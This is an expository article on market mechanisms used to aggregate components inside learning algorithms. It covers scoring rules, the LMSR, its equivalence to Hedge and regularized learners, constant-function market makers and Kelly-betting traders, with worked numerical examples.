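# Market mechanisms used as internal aggregation inside learning algorithms

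## What does it mean to put a market inside a learning algorithm?

Many learning algorithms have several parts, called components, that work on the same problem, and the algorithm needs a rule for combining their outputs into one. The components might be forecasters that each give a probability of rain, classifiers that each label an image, or programs that each propose a robot's next move. The usual rule takes a weighted average of the outputs and shifts weight towards the components that turn out to be right. An internal market instead combines the outputs through prices and payments. Typically, each component holds wealth in an internal currency, which exists only as numbers in the program's memory, and bets with it. The price at which the bets balance serves as the combined answer, and a component that bets well has more to bet with next time.

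Researchers arrived at this idea from two directions. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) traces one line of work back to John Holland's rule-based systems of the 1980s, in which rules bid for the chance to post messages on a shared board. The other line began with prediction markets for people, where traders buy and sell contracts on future events. *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (Chen and Vaughan, 2010) connected these markets to machine learning by showing that a large class of them carries out the same computation as a standard family of learning algorithms. Most of the vocabulary comes from that connection.

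### Learning from expert advice

In prediction with expert advice, a learner consults N experts over T rounds. An expert is a component that makes a prediction each round and is scored by a loss between 0 (perfect) and 1 (as bad as possible). At the start of each round, the learner gives the experts non-negative weights that sum to 1. Then the outcome arrives, each expert incurs its loss, and the learner incurs the weighted average of those losses. This average is also the learner's expected loss if it follows one expert chosen at random, with the weights as probabilities. *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1997) illustrates the problem with a gambler who lets his friends bet for him and, before each race, divides a fixed sum among them according to how well they have been doing.

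The set-up doesn't restrict how the losses arise. An adversary who knows the learner's method may choose them, and all the experts may be useless, so no method can guarantee a small total loss. Learners are therefore usually judged by their regret, which is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single expert in hindsight. A learner has "no regret" if its regret per round shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows.

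The obvious method, "follow the leader", fails this test. It puts all the weight on the expert with the lowest loss so far. Chen and Vaughan give a case with two experts whose losses are 1/2 and 0 in the first round, then 0 and 1, then 1 and 0, alternating from there. The lead changes after every round, so the learner always backs the expert that is about to lose. Over T rounds, it loses about T, while each expert loses only about T/2. More generally, Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, shows that an adversary can force a regret of at least half a unit per round on any deterministic method that commits to one choice at a time.

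Hedge avoids the trap by spreading its weight. It also goes by the names multiplicative weights, exponential weights and randomized weighted majority, and its formula is

w_i = exp(−η L_i) / Σ_j exp(−η L_j)

where L_i is the cumulative loss of expert i so far and η, a positive number, is the learning rate. The learner can get the same result round by round: multiply each expert's weight by exp(−η × its latest loss), then rescale so that the weights sum to 1. Suppose η is 0.5 and two experts have so far lost 3 and 5. Their weights stand in the ratio exp(0.5 × 2), or about 2.72 to 1, which makes them 0.73 and 0.27. Only the gap counts, so experts with losses of 103 and 105 would get the same weights.

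Hartline explains that a small learning rate η keeps the learner stable against adversarial noise but slow to find the good experts, and a large η does the reverse. With η set to √(ln N / T), the regret of Hedge is at most 2√(T ln N). For 10 experts and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 303, or 0.03 per round, whatever the losses are. With 1,000 experts it rises only to about 526, because it depends on the logarithm of N. The learner can therefore use many experts even if most of them are poor.

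### Paying for a forecast

Hedge takes the losses as given. When the experts state probabilities, the designer has to decide how a probability and an outcome turn into a loss or a reward, and this decision affects what a self-interested forecaster will report. A scoring rule is a payment that depends on the reported probabilities and on what then happens. It is proper if a forecaster who wants the highest expected payment can do no better than report its true belief, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. (For a program, "belief" means simply the probability it has computed before anything influences what it reports.)

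Two strictly proper rules recur throughout the literature. For a report p, when outcome i occurs, they pay

quadratic: s_i(p) = a_i + b (2p_i − Σ_j p_j²)

logarithmic: s_i(p) = a_i + b log p_i

where the a_i are arbitrary constants, b is a positive number that sets the stakes, and log is the natural logarithm. Take the quadratic rule with every a_i at 0 and b at 1, and a forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.7. An honest report earns 0.58 on average, and an exaggerated report of 0.9 earns 0.50. Now replace the rule with one that simply pays the probability placed on whatever happened. Honesty still earns 0.58, but a report of 1 earns 0.70, so the forecaster gains by feigning certainty. Paying in this way amounts to charging the absolute distance between forecast and outcome, which is a common loss in machine learning and is not proper.

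With three or more outcomes, the logarithmic rule is the only proper rule whose payment depends solely on the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred (Hanson, 2007, *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*). Under this rule, a forecaster who gave that outcome a probability of zero owes an infinite amount.

### From a scoring rule to a market

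A scoring rule evaluates each forecaster separately, so a sponsor who uses one to pay ten forecasters makes ten payments and gets ten forecasts. An ordinary betting market produces a single price, but it needs people willing to take each side of every bet. Hanson designed the market scoring rule to combine the two. The market keeps one current forecast, which any trader may replace. A trader who changes it from p to p′ receives the score of the new forecast and pays the score of the old one, earning s_i(p′) − s_i(p) if outcome i occurs. This amount may be negative.

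The trader has no control over p, so the subtraction does not change the scoring rule's incentive. A myopic trader, one who cares only about the payoff of the current transaction, does best by moving the forecast to its own belief. A trader who expects to come back may instead bluff now to profit later from other traders' mistakes, as Chen and Pennock note in *Designing Markets for Prediction* (2010). The scheme is also cheap for the sponsor. Each trader in effect pays the score of the one before, so the sponsor owes only the difference between the last forecast's score and the first one's, however many traders took part.

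When the scoring rule is logarithmic, this construction is called the logarithmic market scoring rule, or LMSR. A trader who moves the forecast from p to p′ receives b log(p′_i / p_i) if outcome i occurs, and a sponsor who starts the market with equal probabilities on N outcomes can lose at most b log N.

The LMSR has a second form in which nobody reports a probability. An automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and takes the other side of every trade, offers one security for each outcome. Security i pays 1 if outcome i occurs and 0 otherwise. Write q_i for the number of shares of security i that traders hold. A cost function C fixes what a trade costs: a trader who changes the holdings from q to q′ pays C(q′) − C(q). For the LMSR,

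C(q) = b log Σ_i exp(q_i / b)

and the price of security i, for a very small purchase, is the slope of C with respect to q_i:

p_i = exp(q_i / b) / Σ_j exp(q_j / b)

These prices are positive and sum to 1, so they can serve as a probability distribution over the outcomes. They also correspond exactly to the Hedge weights, with shares in place of negative losses.

A single trade shows that the two forms agree. Suppose b is 100, the outcomes are yes and no, and no one holds any shares, so both prices are 0.5. A trader who gives yes a probability of 0.6 buys yes shares until their price is 0.6. By the price formula, this takes 100 ln(0.6/0.4) = 40.55 shares. They cost C(40.55, 0) − C(0, 0) = 100 ln 1.25 = 22.31, or about 0.55 a share, because the price rises during the purchase. If yes occurs, the shares pay 40.55 and the trader gains 18.23; otherwise the trader loses the 22.31. The scoring-rule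 form uses no shares but gives the same results, 100 ln(0.6/0.5) = 18.23 if yes occurs and 100 ln(0.4/0.5) = −22.31 if no occurs.

By the trader's own probabilities, this trade has an expected profit of 0.6 × 18.23 − 0.4 × 22.31, or 2.01. Stopping at a price of 0.55 would have given an expected profit of 1.50, and moving the price to 0.7 would have given an expected loss of 0.24. If a second trader then moves the price from 0.6 to 0.8 and yes occurs, the second trader gains 100 ln(0.8/0.6), or 28.77. The market maker has then lost 47.00 to the two traders combined, the same amount it would have lost to a single trader who moved the price from 0.5 to 0.8. It can never lose more than 100 ln 2, or 69.31.

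The number b is the liquidity parameter, and the larger it is, the less a given trade moves the price. The 40.55 shares that moved the price from 0.5 to 0.6 would have moved it to 0.98 with b at 10, and only to 0.51 with b at 1,000. The market maker's greatest possible loss is proportional to b, so it is 6.93 in the first case and 693 in the second. Chen and Pennock call the choice of b "more art than science" in practice. *Carroll Mechanisms* (Brown and McCormick, 2026) describes b in terms of capital: the larger b is, the more money it takes to move prices. So when the traders are components with limited wealth, b helps determine how much influence a given amount of wealth has on the price.

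### Three designs

The word "market" covers three rather different constructions inside learning algorithms.

In Chen and Vaughan's simulated market maker, the learner sets up a market with one security per expert and makes all the trades itself. After each round it sells shares of every expert's security back to the market maker in proportion to that expert's loss, so the securities of the experts who did worst fall in price relative to the rest. The resulting prices are the output, and the learner uses them as its weights in the next round. The payments are bookkeeping, because the learner is both the market maker and its only customer, and they matter only for proving bounds on regret. The experts only supply predictions and take no part in the trading.

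In a market of budgeted traders, the components trade a security on the event in question, such as a contract that pays 1 if it rains. Components whose probability is above the price buy, those below it sell, and after the event the losers' stakes go to the winners. The market's output is the price. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, analysed traders who use Kelly betting, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. In their market the price equals the average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by wealth. If one trader holds three quarters of the wealth and gives the event 0.8, and another holds the remaining quarter and gives it 0.4, the price is 0.7. The traders don't choose their beliefs or their stakes. A formula sets the bets, and in the simulations with full Kelly betting each trader's belief stayed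 fixed while wealth moved from the inaccurate traders to the accurate ones.

Machine-learning papers often call this design an artificial prediction market. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes the common training procedure, in which each trader's budget changes with the accuracy of its predictions on training examples. Budgeted traders can also trade with an automated market maker. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) placed ten language-model traders in an LMSR market. Each began with 100 dollars and carried its wealth across 50 questions. A trader bought only when its stated confidence was above the price of the outcome it predicted, and spent a share of its wealth equal to the gap, up to a cap. At a price of 0.6, a trader with a stated confidence of 0.8 would spend a fifth of its wealth. The LMSR's role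 here differs from its role in a simulated market maker because the traders' own purchases move the price.

An auction for the right to act suits problems that require a series of actions. The components bid for control of the current state of the task, e.g. a robot's position or a half-finished calculation. The winner pays, performs its action, collects any reward, and then sells the altered state to the next winner. The output is the sequence of the winners' actions. In the basic scheme that Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh set out, no component can bid more than its wealth, and each winner pays its bid to the previous one. A component that pays 5 for the state, earns a reward of 1 and sells the result for 7 ends up 3 richer. These payments can pass a reward at the end of a long chain back to the components that acted early, an idea that goes back to Holland's "bucket brigade".

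The components' bids in such an auction may be fixed in advance or learned. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh treat the components as programs with built-in bids, which the system draws from a large collection. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) lets every component learn its own bidding policy to maximise its own gains, and charges the winner the second-highest bid.

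### Fixed and payoff-driven components

This difference determines whether the designer has to worry about incentives, and it applies across the three designs. Some components are fixed functions, such as a physics formula or a classifier that has finished training. A fixed component returns the same output for the same input under any payment rule, so no rule can make it misreport. The designer then only has to check whether the payments shift influence to the components that deserve it.

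A component is payoff-driven when something adjusts its reports according to what they earn. Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, modelled experts who hold a private belief, may report any probability they like, and care about the weight they receive. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, give the human example of pollsters whom the website FiveThirtyEight scored in public and whose influence on its election forecasts varied with their scores. A rule is incentive compatible if each component does best by reporting its true belief. A proper loss guarantees this for an expert that cares only about its loss, but not for one that cares about its weight, which also depends on how badly the others do. Freeman and colleagues construct a case in which an expert raises its expected weight by reporting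 something it does not believe. A simulated market maker can therefore also be manipulated if its experts can choose their predictions, even though they never trade.

Training can make a program payoff-driven even if the program has no intentions. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) gives each language-model agent a small neural network that calculates its bids. Under the second-price rule, the designers hold the bids at the truthful level, but in another variant they train the network to maximise the agent's profit. This training favours whatever bids are profitable under the payment rule, whether or not they are truthful.

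Selection can also shape the bids in a market whose components never learn. The agents in *Economy of Minds* (2026) are language models with different prompts, each with a fixed bid and a stock of wealth. The system removes agents that go broke because they bid more than their actions bring in, and it lets newcomers enter. The surviving bids therefore move towards what the actions are worth, at least while payoffs stay stable and the same situations keep coming up. This selection helps the designer because overbidding loses money. If the payment rule made some form of misreporting profitable, the same process would keep the agents that misreport and remove their honest competitors.

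## Why is an automated market maker the same algorithm as a regularized learner?

The LMSR's prices and Hedge's weights have the same formula because of a more general correspondence between market makers and learning algorithms. Chen and Vaughan prove that any market maker with a bounded loss and gradually moving prices yields a learning algorithm with low regret. They also show that choosing a convex cost function for a market amounts to choosing a regularizer for a learner.

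### From prices to weights

In Chen and Vaughan's simulated market, each expert counts as an outcome, and the learner sells εℓ_i shares of security i when expert i incurs a loss ℓ_i. The number ε is positive, and the designer picks it. The market starts with no shares outstanding, so once the experts have cumulative losses L, the holdings are q = −εL. The weight of expert i in the next round is the price of its security at those holdings:

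w_i = p_i(−εL)

Suppose three experts have cumulative losses of 2, 3 and 5, and the learner sells one share per unit of loss to an LMSR market maker with b = 2. The holdings are −2, −3 and −5. Dividing by b and taking exponentials gives 0.368, 0.223 and 0.082, and rescaling these to sum to 1 gives prices of about 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12. Hedge with a learning rate of 0.5 computes the same three exponentials, so its weights equal these prices.

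Other cost functions also work, as long as their prices are never negative and always sum to 1. Chen and Vaughan call such a cost function valid and prove that C is valid exactly when it has three properties. C must be differentiable, so that prices exist. It must never fall when holdings rise, so that prices are never negative. Adding k shares of every security must raise C by exactly k, so that prices sum to 1. This last property also rules out risk-free profit. One share of each security pays 1 in total whatever happens, so if the prices summed to 0.9, a trader could guarantee a profit by buying a small, equal amount of every security.

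### The proof of the regret bound

The bound depends on two numbers. The first, B, is an upper limit on the market maker's loss over all holdings q and outcomes i. If outcome i occurs, the market maker has collected C(q) − C(0) and owes q_i to the holders of security i, so it loses q_i − (C(q) − C(0)).

The second number, φ, measures how fast prices move. Prices are φ-stable if they are continuous and piecewise differentiable, and if at every q

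Σ_i Σ_j |∂p_i/∂q_j| ≤ φ

If no holding changes by more than ε, the prices of all the securities together then move by at most εφ.

The proof first compares the learner's loss in one round, Σ w_i ℓ_i, with the money it receives for its shares. The weights are the opening prices, so ε times this loss is what the shares would fetch if prices stayed fixed during the sale. But by the time a fraction x of the sale is complete, the prices have moved by at most xεφ in total, and each price applies to at most ε shares. Integrating over x from 0 to 1 shows that the actual proceeds differ from the value at opening prices by at most ε²φ/2.

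Over T rounds, the learner therefore receives at least εL_A − Tε²φ/2, where L_A is its total loss. Now imagine that the security of the best expert, whose total loss is L*, turns out to be the winning one. The learner has sold εL* shares that it never owned, so it owes the market maker εL*. The market maker's loss is the learner's proceeds minus this debt, and it can't exceed B:

εL_A − Tε²φ/2 − εL* ≤ B

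Rearranging and dividing by ε gives

L_A − L* ≤ B/ε + εφT/2

The left side is the regret. A small ε inflates the first term on the right, and a large ε inflates the second. The two are equal at ε = √(2B/(φT)), where their sum is smallest, and the result is

regret ≤ √(2BφT)

The regret therefore grows with the square root of T, and regret per round shrinks to zero. The designer needs to know T to set ε. If T is unknown, the learner can restart in periods of exponentially increasing length, which, according to Chen and Vaughan, increases the regret by a factor of log T.

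For the LMSR, B is b log N. The absolute values of the derivatives of its price formula sum to (2/b) Σ p_i(1 − p_i), which never exceeds 2/b, so φ is 2/b. The best ε is then b√(log N / T). The weights depend on ε only through the ratio ε/b, which equals √(log N / T), the usual learning rate for Hedge. The regret bound becomes √(2 × b log N × 2/b × T) = 2√(T log N), the standard bound for Hedge. An earlier paper on combinatorial markets went in the opposite direction, deriving the LMSR's maximum loss from Hedge's regret bound.

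### One function in three roles

Follow the regularized leader, or FTRL, is a family of learning algorithms that repair the instability of follow the leader. An FTRL learner picks the weights w that minimise

w·L + R(w)/η

where w·L is the loss that those weights would have incurred in the past, and R is a convex penalty called the regularizer.

A market with a convex cost function solves the same problem. Convexity here means that a bundle of securities never gets cheaper as traders buy more of it. Chen and Vaughan show that every valid convex cost function has the form

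C(q) = sup_p (p·q − α(p))

where p ranges over all probability distributions on the outcomes and α is a convex function. The p that achieves the maximum is the price vector. Substituting q = −εL, the prices are the weights that maximise −εw·L − α(w), or equivalently minimise w·L + α(w)/ε. This is the FTRL rule with α as the regularizer. For the LMSR, α(p) is b Σ p_i log p_i, the negative of the entropy times b. It is lowest when all the weights are equal, so it pulls the learner towards an even spread.

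The function α also has a meaning in terms of scoring rules. If s is the scoring rule that corresponds to the market, then

α(p) = Σ_i p_i s_i(p)

which is the score that an honest forecaster with belief p expects to receive. The logarithmic rule pays b log p_i, and averaging this over p gives the LMSR's α again. A designer can also start from α and recover the scoring rule:

s_i(p) = α(p) − Σ_j p_j ∂α/∂p_j + ∂α/∂p_i

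The designer can choose a cost function, a regularizer or a strictly proper scoring rule, and under mild smoothness conditions that choice determines the other two. The market maker's loss is at most the difference between the highest and lowest values of the regularizer α. In the LMSR, α ranges from 0, when the forecast puts all probability on one outcome, to −b log N, when the forecast is uniform, so the maximum loss is b log N.

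The quadratic scoring rule, for which α is b Σ p_i², leads to a different learner. This is online gradient descent, which shifts the weights in proportion to the losses and then moves them to the nearest valid distribution. With b = 4 and one share sold per unit of loss, cumulative losses of 2, 3 and 5 give weights of 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125. With b = 2 they give 0.625, 0.375 and 0, so the worst expert drops out, whereas Hedge always leaves it some weight. Chen and Vaughan's theorem bounds this learner's regret by N√T, which is 1,000 for 10 experts and 10,000 rounds, compared with 303 for Hedge. The correspondence is also limited when a price reaches zero, because Chen and Vaughan prove that the scoring-rule and cost-function forms pay traders the same amounts only while all prices are positive.

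Random utility models from economics give a third route to these algorithms. In these models, a person picks the option with the highest value after a random shock is added to each. Melo (2022), in *Learning in Random Utility Models via Online Decision Problems*, studies the expected value of that maximum as a function of the options' values before the shocks. The gradient of this function gives the probability of each choice, just as the gradient of C gives the prices. Melo proves that a large class of these models give no-regret algorithms, and that each is an FTRL algorithm. The most common model, the multinomial logit, is Hedge. The nested logit, in which shocks are correlated within groups of similar options, yields a regularizer that accounts for the grouping. A designer can therefore use the shocks to describe how experts resemble one another, without first writing down a regularizer.

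### Regret and the market maker's loss

The learner's regret and the market maker's loss are slightly different quantities. Take the three experts with weights of 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12 again, and suppose their next losses are 1, 0 and 0.5. The learner's loss is 0.608. It sells 1 share of the first security and half a share of the third, but the LMSR pays it only 0.554 because the prices fall during the sale. The missing 0.053 is the slippage bounded in the proof. The bound, ε²φ/2, is 0.5 here, so it is far from tight. After the sale, the first two experts each have a weight of 0.44.

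*Efficient Market Making via Convex Optimization, and a Connection to Online Learning* (Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan, 2012) compares an automated market maker with follow-the-regularized-leader (FTRL) and attributes the whole difference between them to slippage, the amount a trader pays beyond the bundle's cost at the opening price. In each trade, slippage equals the Bregman divergence of the cost function C, which is the height of C at the new holdings above its tangent at the old ones. A market maker that charged the opening price for the entire bundle would have a worst-case loss identical in form to FTRL's regret. *Smooth Quadratic Prediction Markets* (Nueve and Waggoner, 2025) proves a tight equivalence for the continuous-time version of FTRL.

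Nueve and Waggoner also treat the slippage as a fee that the designer may change. They replace the divergence with a simpler quadratic fee, (K/2)‖r‖² for a trade r, where K is large enough that the new fee is never below the old one, so the market maker loses no more than before on any given sequence of trades. But traders respond to the higher fee. With the ordinary Euclidean norm, a trader with belief μ who faces prices p does best by buying (μ − p)/K shares, which moves the prices only part of the way to μ. This purchase is a step of gradient descent. If traders with the same belief keep arriving, the prices converge to that belief, but one honest trade is no longer enough to reveal it.

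### Liquidity as an inverse learning rate

For the LMSR, the learning rate is ε/b, or 1/b when the learner sells one share per unit of loss. The table applies three values of b to the experts with losses of 2, 3 and 5.

| b | Learning rate | Weights | Market maker's maximum loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.879, 0.119, 0.002 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.547, 0.331, 0.122 | 2.20 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.356, 0.338, 0.306 | 21.97 |

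In a liquid market a given sale moves prices only slightly, so a given loss changes the weights only slightly. In the duality formula, raising b scales up the regularizer α, which holds the weights closer to an even spread. As b shrinks towards zero, the learner becomes follow the leader. *Axioms for Constant Function Market Makers* (2022) notes that the LMSR tends to a rule with fixed prices as b grows without bound, and the weights of a learner built on that rule would never change.

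The operator of a real market faces a trade-off that the learner can avoid. Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan (2010), in *An Optimization-Based Framework for Automated Market-Making*, define a market's depth as the inverse of the fastest rate at which its prices can move. They show that as depth increases, the gap between the buying and selling prices shrinks, while the operator's worst-case loss grows at least in proportion. These two effects cancel in the learner's regret bound, since B is proportional to b and φ to 1/b. The learner can offset any b by changing the size ε of its own trades, but the choice of b matters in a real market because the operator can't control how much its customers trade.

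*Adaptive Liquidity in Prediction Markets via Online Learning* (Nueve, Frongillo and colleagues, 2026) uses an online learner to set the liquidity level. It blends several cost functions with different liquidity levels into one market and treats each level as an expert. An expert's loss combines its slippage relative to the other levels with the market maker's exposure if the worst outcome occurs. After each trade, the learner shifts weight among the levels. Each shift changes the cost function, which could let a trader make a sure profit by buying before the change and selling after it. To prevent this, the market adds a fee that covers the largest possible drop in C. Under some conditions on the early rounds, the regret against the best sequence of liquidity levels with a limited number of switches is of order √(T log T). This regret is based on the designers' own mixture of slippage and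 exposure, so a low value doesn't imply better forecasts.

### Large outcome spaces

Offering one security per outcome is impractical when there are many outcomes. A race between 10 horses has 3,628,800 possible finishing orders, and pricing bets of the form "horse A beats horse B" with the LMSR belongs to a class of counting problems with no known efficient algorithm. The 2010 paper by Abernethy and colleagues instead starts from a small set of securities that the operator chooses, such as one for each of the 45 pairs of horses, and builds a market maker for them.

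They derive the market maker's form from conditions on its behaviour. If splitting a purchase into parts never changes its total cost, then some cost function C describes the charges. If buying a bundle never lowers its price, C is convex. If no trade can guarantee a profit, the prices must lie in the convex hull of the payoffs, meaning the set of all weighted averages of what the securities pay under the different outcomes. And if traders can express any belief, the prices must be able to reach all of that hull. The cost function then has the same form as before,

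C(q) = sup_x (x·q − R(x))

except that x ranges over the convex hull instead of the probability distributions. In learning terms, the learner now chooses a point from a general convex set, e.g. a mixture of routes through a network, and the expert problem is the special case in which the points are lists of weights.

One example is a market on where a satellite will fall to Earth. There are infinitely many possible landing points, but the market needs only three securities, one for each coordinate of the location. The convex hull of the possible payoffs is a solid ball. With a quadratic regularizer R scaled by λ, the cost function C has a simple formula and the market maker can lose at most λ.

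For the horse pairs, even the hull is intractable. Abernethy and colleagues therefore let the prices range over a larger set with a short description. In this set, for instance, the prices of "A beats B" and "B beats A" must sum to 1, and the prices of "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A" must sum to at least 1. Some prices in the larger set offer traders a sure profit, but this doesn't raise the market maker's worst-case loss, because other traders have already paid for that profit by pushing the prices out of the hull. If the set is instead too small and leaves out the payoffs of some possible outcome, traders can extract unlimited money.

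### Exchanges without cash

Cryptocurrency exchanges use a similar device for another purpose. A constant-function market maker holds reserves of several assets and accepts any trade that leaves a function F of its reserves unchanged. It involves no cash, event or final payout. On Uniswap, a popular exchange of this kind, F is √(x₁x₂) for reserves x₁ and x₂. If the reserves are 100 units of each asset, a trader who hands over 25 units of the first receives 20 of the second, since 125 × 80 = 100 × 100.

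Frongillo, Papireddygari and Waggoner (2023), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of CFMMs and Equivalence to Prediction Markets*, prove that constant-function market makers (CFMMs) are equivalent to prediction markets with a cost function. Their key step is to remove cash from the prediction market. A bundle of one share of every security always pays exactly 1, so it can replace a unit of money, and a trader who would pay c for some shares can hand over c shares of each security instead. Setting F(x) = −C(−x) then turns the cost function C into the function F that a CFMM holds constant. The minus signs are needed because F takes the CFMM's reserves as input, while C takes the shares the prediction market has sold. In the other direction, C(q) is the number c for which reserves of c units of each asset, minus q, give F its starting value.

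For Uniswap with F held at k, the conversion yields

C(q) = ½ (q₁ + q₂ + √(4k² + (q₁ − q₂)²))

and the matching scoring rule pays −k√((1 − p)/p), where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Statisticians already knew this rule as the loss function of boosting, a method that builds an accurate classifier from many weak ones.

The exchange is thus a no-regret learner as well. Its cost function has B = k and φ = 1/k, so Chen and Vaughan's theorem bounds its regret with two experts at √(2T), or about 141 over 10,000 rounds. For Hedge with two experts, φ is only 1/b, and the same theorem gives a bound of about 118. Uniswap's pricing rule would therefore work as a learner, but with a slightly weaker guarantee than Hedge's.

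Unlike a prediction market, which can issue unlimited shares, an exchange can't hand out assets it doesn't have, and the simple conversion may drive its reserves below zero. Frongillo and colleagues give a second construction that ties liquidity to the reserves, so that doubling the reserves doubles the liquidity without changing the exchange rates.

### Simulated trades and real traders

The experts' losses determine the sales in Chen and Vaughan's construction, whether or not those sales would be profitable, and no security pays out. The theorem therefore provides no evidence about how a self-interested trader would behave, or whether an expert that wants more weight would report honestly.

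Chen and Vaughan suggest that the connection may help explain why real prediction markets produce good estimates, since the market maker in effect learns a distribution using the trades as training data. The theorem gives this explanation little support, because it limits how much money the market maker loses, and that limit holds even if the traders buy at random and the prices are worthless as forecasts. A small loss does not show that the prices are accurate either. In the bound that Abernethy and colleagues derived in 2010, the market maker's loss is largest when the final prices are closest to what happens, because it has then paid traders for correct information. The accuracy of the prices depends on what the traders know and why they trade, and the theorem makes no assumption about either.

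Hedge and its LMSR version produce identical weights in every round, so the market form does not improve the learner's predictions. Its practical benefit is that designers can use methods from one field in the other. For example, Chen, Vaughan and three co-authors showed that an extension of Hedge to rankings can approximate LMSR prices over finishing orders. A designer who wants different predictions from a simulated market maker has to change the cost function or the size of the trades, which means changing the regularizer or the learning rate.

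## What does a market of traders with limited budgets compute?

When the components of a learner trade for themselves, the price depends on how each one sets its stake from its belief and wealth. If they all use the Kelly rule, the market performs Bayesian model averaging, weighting each component by the posterior probability that it is the right one. Other betting rules lead to other averages, and under some rules wealth does not affect the price.

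### The Kelly bet and the price

Suppose that a contract costs m and pays 1 if an event occurs. A trader gives the event a probability p above m and spends a fraction f of its wealth on the contract. This multiplies its wealth by 1 − f + f/m if the event occurs and by 1 − f if it doesn't. The Kelly rule picks the f that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth:

f = (p − m) / (1 − m)

A trader whose p is below m bets against the event, at a price of 1 − m, and stakes the fraction (m − p)/m. Given these stakes, a trader on either side of the bet who starts with wealth w ends up with w × p/m if the event occurs and w × (1 − p)/(1 − m) if it doesn't.

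Beygelzimer and colleagues assume that traders take the price as given and that the auctioneer who matches their orders makes neither a profit nor a loss. Total wealth therefore stays constant. If it starts at 1, it must still be 1 after the event occurs, so Σ w_i p_i / m = 1, and hence

m = Σ w_i p_i

The market price is the wealth-weighted average described earlier. Suppose traders A and B each hold half of a total wealth of 1 and assign the event probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4. The price is then 0.6. A stakes half of its wealth, 0.25, on the event and gets 0.417 contracts. B stakes a third of its wealth, 0.167, against the event at a price of 0.4 and also gets 0.417 contracts, so the orders match. If the event occurs, A ends up with 2/3 of the wealth and B with 1/3.

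### Wealth as a posterior

The factor p_i/m also appears in Bayes' rule. If w_i is the prior probability that trader i is the correct model of the world, then p_i is the probability of the event under that model, m is the event's overall probability, and w_i p_i / m is the model's posterior probability. Kelly bettors thus redistribute their wealth by Bayes' rule, although no trader performs the calculation.

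Suppose in a second round A assigns the new event a probability of 0.9 and B assigns it 0.3. The price is 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.7, closer to A's belief because A is now richer. This time the event does not occur. A's wealth falls to 2/3 × 0.1/0.3, or 0.222, and B's rises to 0.778. The table also shows each forecast's log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability placed on what happened.

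| | Initial wealth | Round 1 forecast | Wealth after "yes" | Round 2 forecast | Wealth after "no" | Total log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trader A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.667 | 0.9 | 0.222 | 2.53 |
| Trader B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.333 | 0.3 | 0.778 | 1.27 |
| Market | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 1.71 |

The market has lost 0.44 more than B, the better trader. To find the most it could have lost, multiply together a trader's gains and losses over all the rounds. Each factor is the trader's probability for the outcome divided by the market's, so the trader's final wealth is

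w_i × exp(L − L_i)

where w_i is its initial wealth, L is the market's total log loss and L_i is the trader's. No trader can own more than all the wealth, so this quantity is at most 1, and

L ≤ L_i + ln(1/w_i)

for every trader, including the best one. With two equally rich traders the limit is ln 2, or 0.69. With 1,000 it is 6.91, however many rounds they play and even if an adversary chooses the outcomes.

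All traders share the factor exp(L), so their wealth is proportional to w_i exp(−L_i). These are the Hedge weights for log loss with a learning rate of 1. The general bound for Hedge grows with √T, but this one doesn't grow with T, because the learner incurs the loss of the experts' average forecast instead of the average of their losses. Under log loss, the loss of the average forecast is never larger than the average loss and is often much smaller.

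A market can learn even if its traders' beliefs never change. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 Kelly traders who started with equal wealth and bet repeatedly on an event with a true probability of 0.5. Each trader had a fixed belief drawn at random between 0 and 1. The price closely followed the observed frequency of the event. In one run, after the event had occurred in 10 of the first 15 rounds, the distribution of wealth across beliefs matched the Beta distribution that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would hold after the same 15 trials.

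A market without an explicit price can do the same computation. In a wagering mechanism, each component reports a forecast and a stake, and its payoff depends on how its forecast scores relative to the others'. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (Luo, Pennock and Wang, 2026) shows that one such mechanism recovers Bayesian model averaging if the components report honestly and reinvest their winnings.

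### When the best trader is not good enough

The bound compares the market with the best single trader, and even that trader may predict badly. *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Kets, Pennock and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with two traders and an event whose true probability is 0.6. One trader always puts the probability at 0.3 and the other at 0.8. Kets and colleagues prove that under full Kelly betting, the trader with the lowest expected log loss eventually holds all the wealth. In this example that is the trader at 0.8, so the price converges to 0.8.

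At that price the expected log loss is 0.778 per round. A fixed mixture with 40% of the weight on the first trader and 60% on the second would forecast exactly 0.6 and lose 0.673, and a constant forecast of 0.5 would lose 0.693. Over 10,000 rounds the market loses about 1,050 more than the mixture, although its total loss stays within 0.69 of the best trader's. The market performs badly because Bayes' rule assumes that one of the two traders' hypotheses is true, and here both are false.

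Betting less is one remedy. A fractional Kelly trader stakes only a fraction λ of the Kelly bet. As Beygelzimer and colleagues show, this is the same as making the full Kelly bet with the belief

λp + (1 − λ)m

so the trader behaves as if it had moved its belief towards the price. With λ at 1 it ignores the market's opinion, and with λ at 0 it accepts that opinion and doesn't trade. If the traders use different fractions, the price is the average of their original beliefs with weights λ_i w_i. Halving A's fraction in the first round of the earlier example would lower the price from 0.6 to 0.533.

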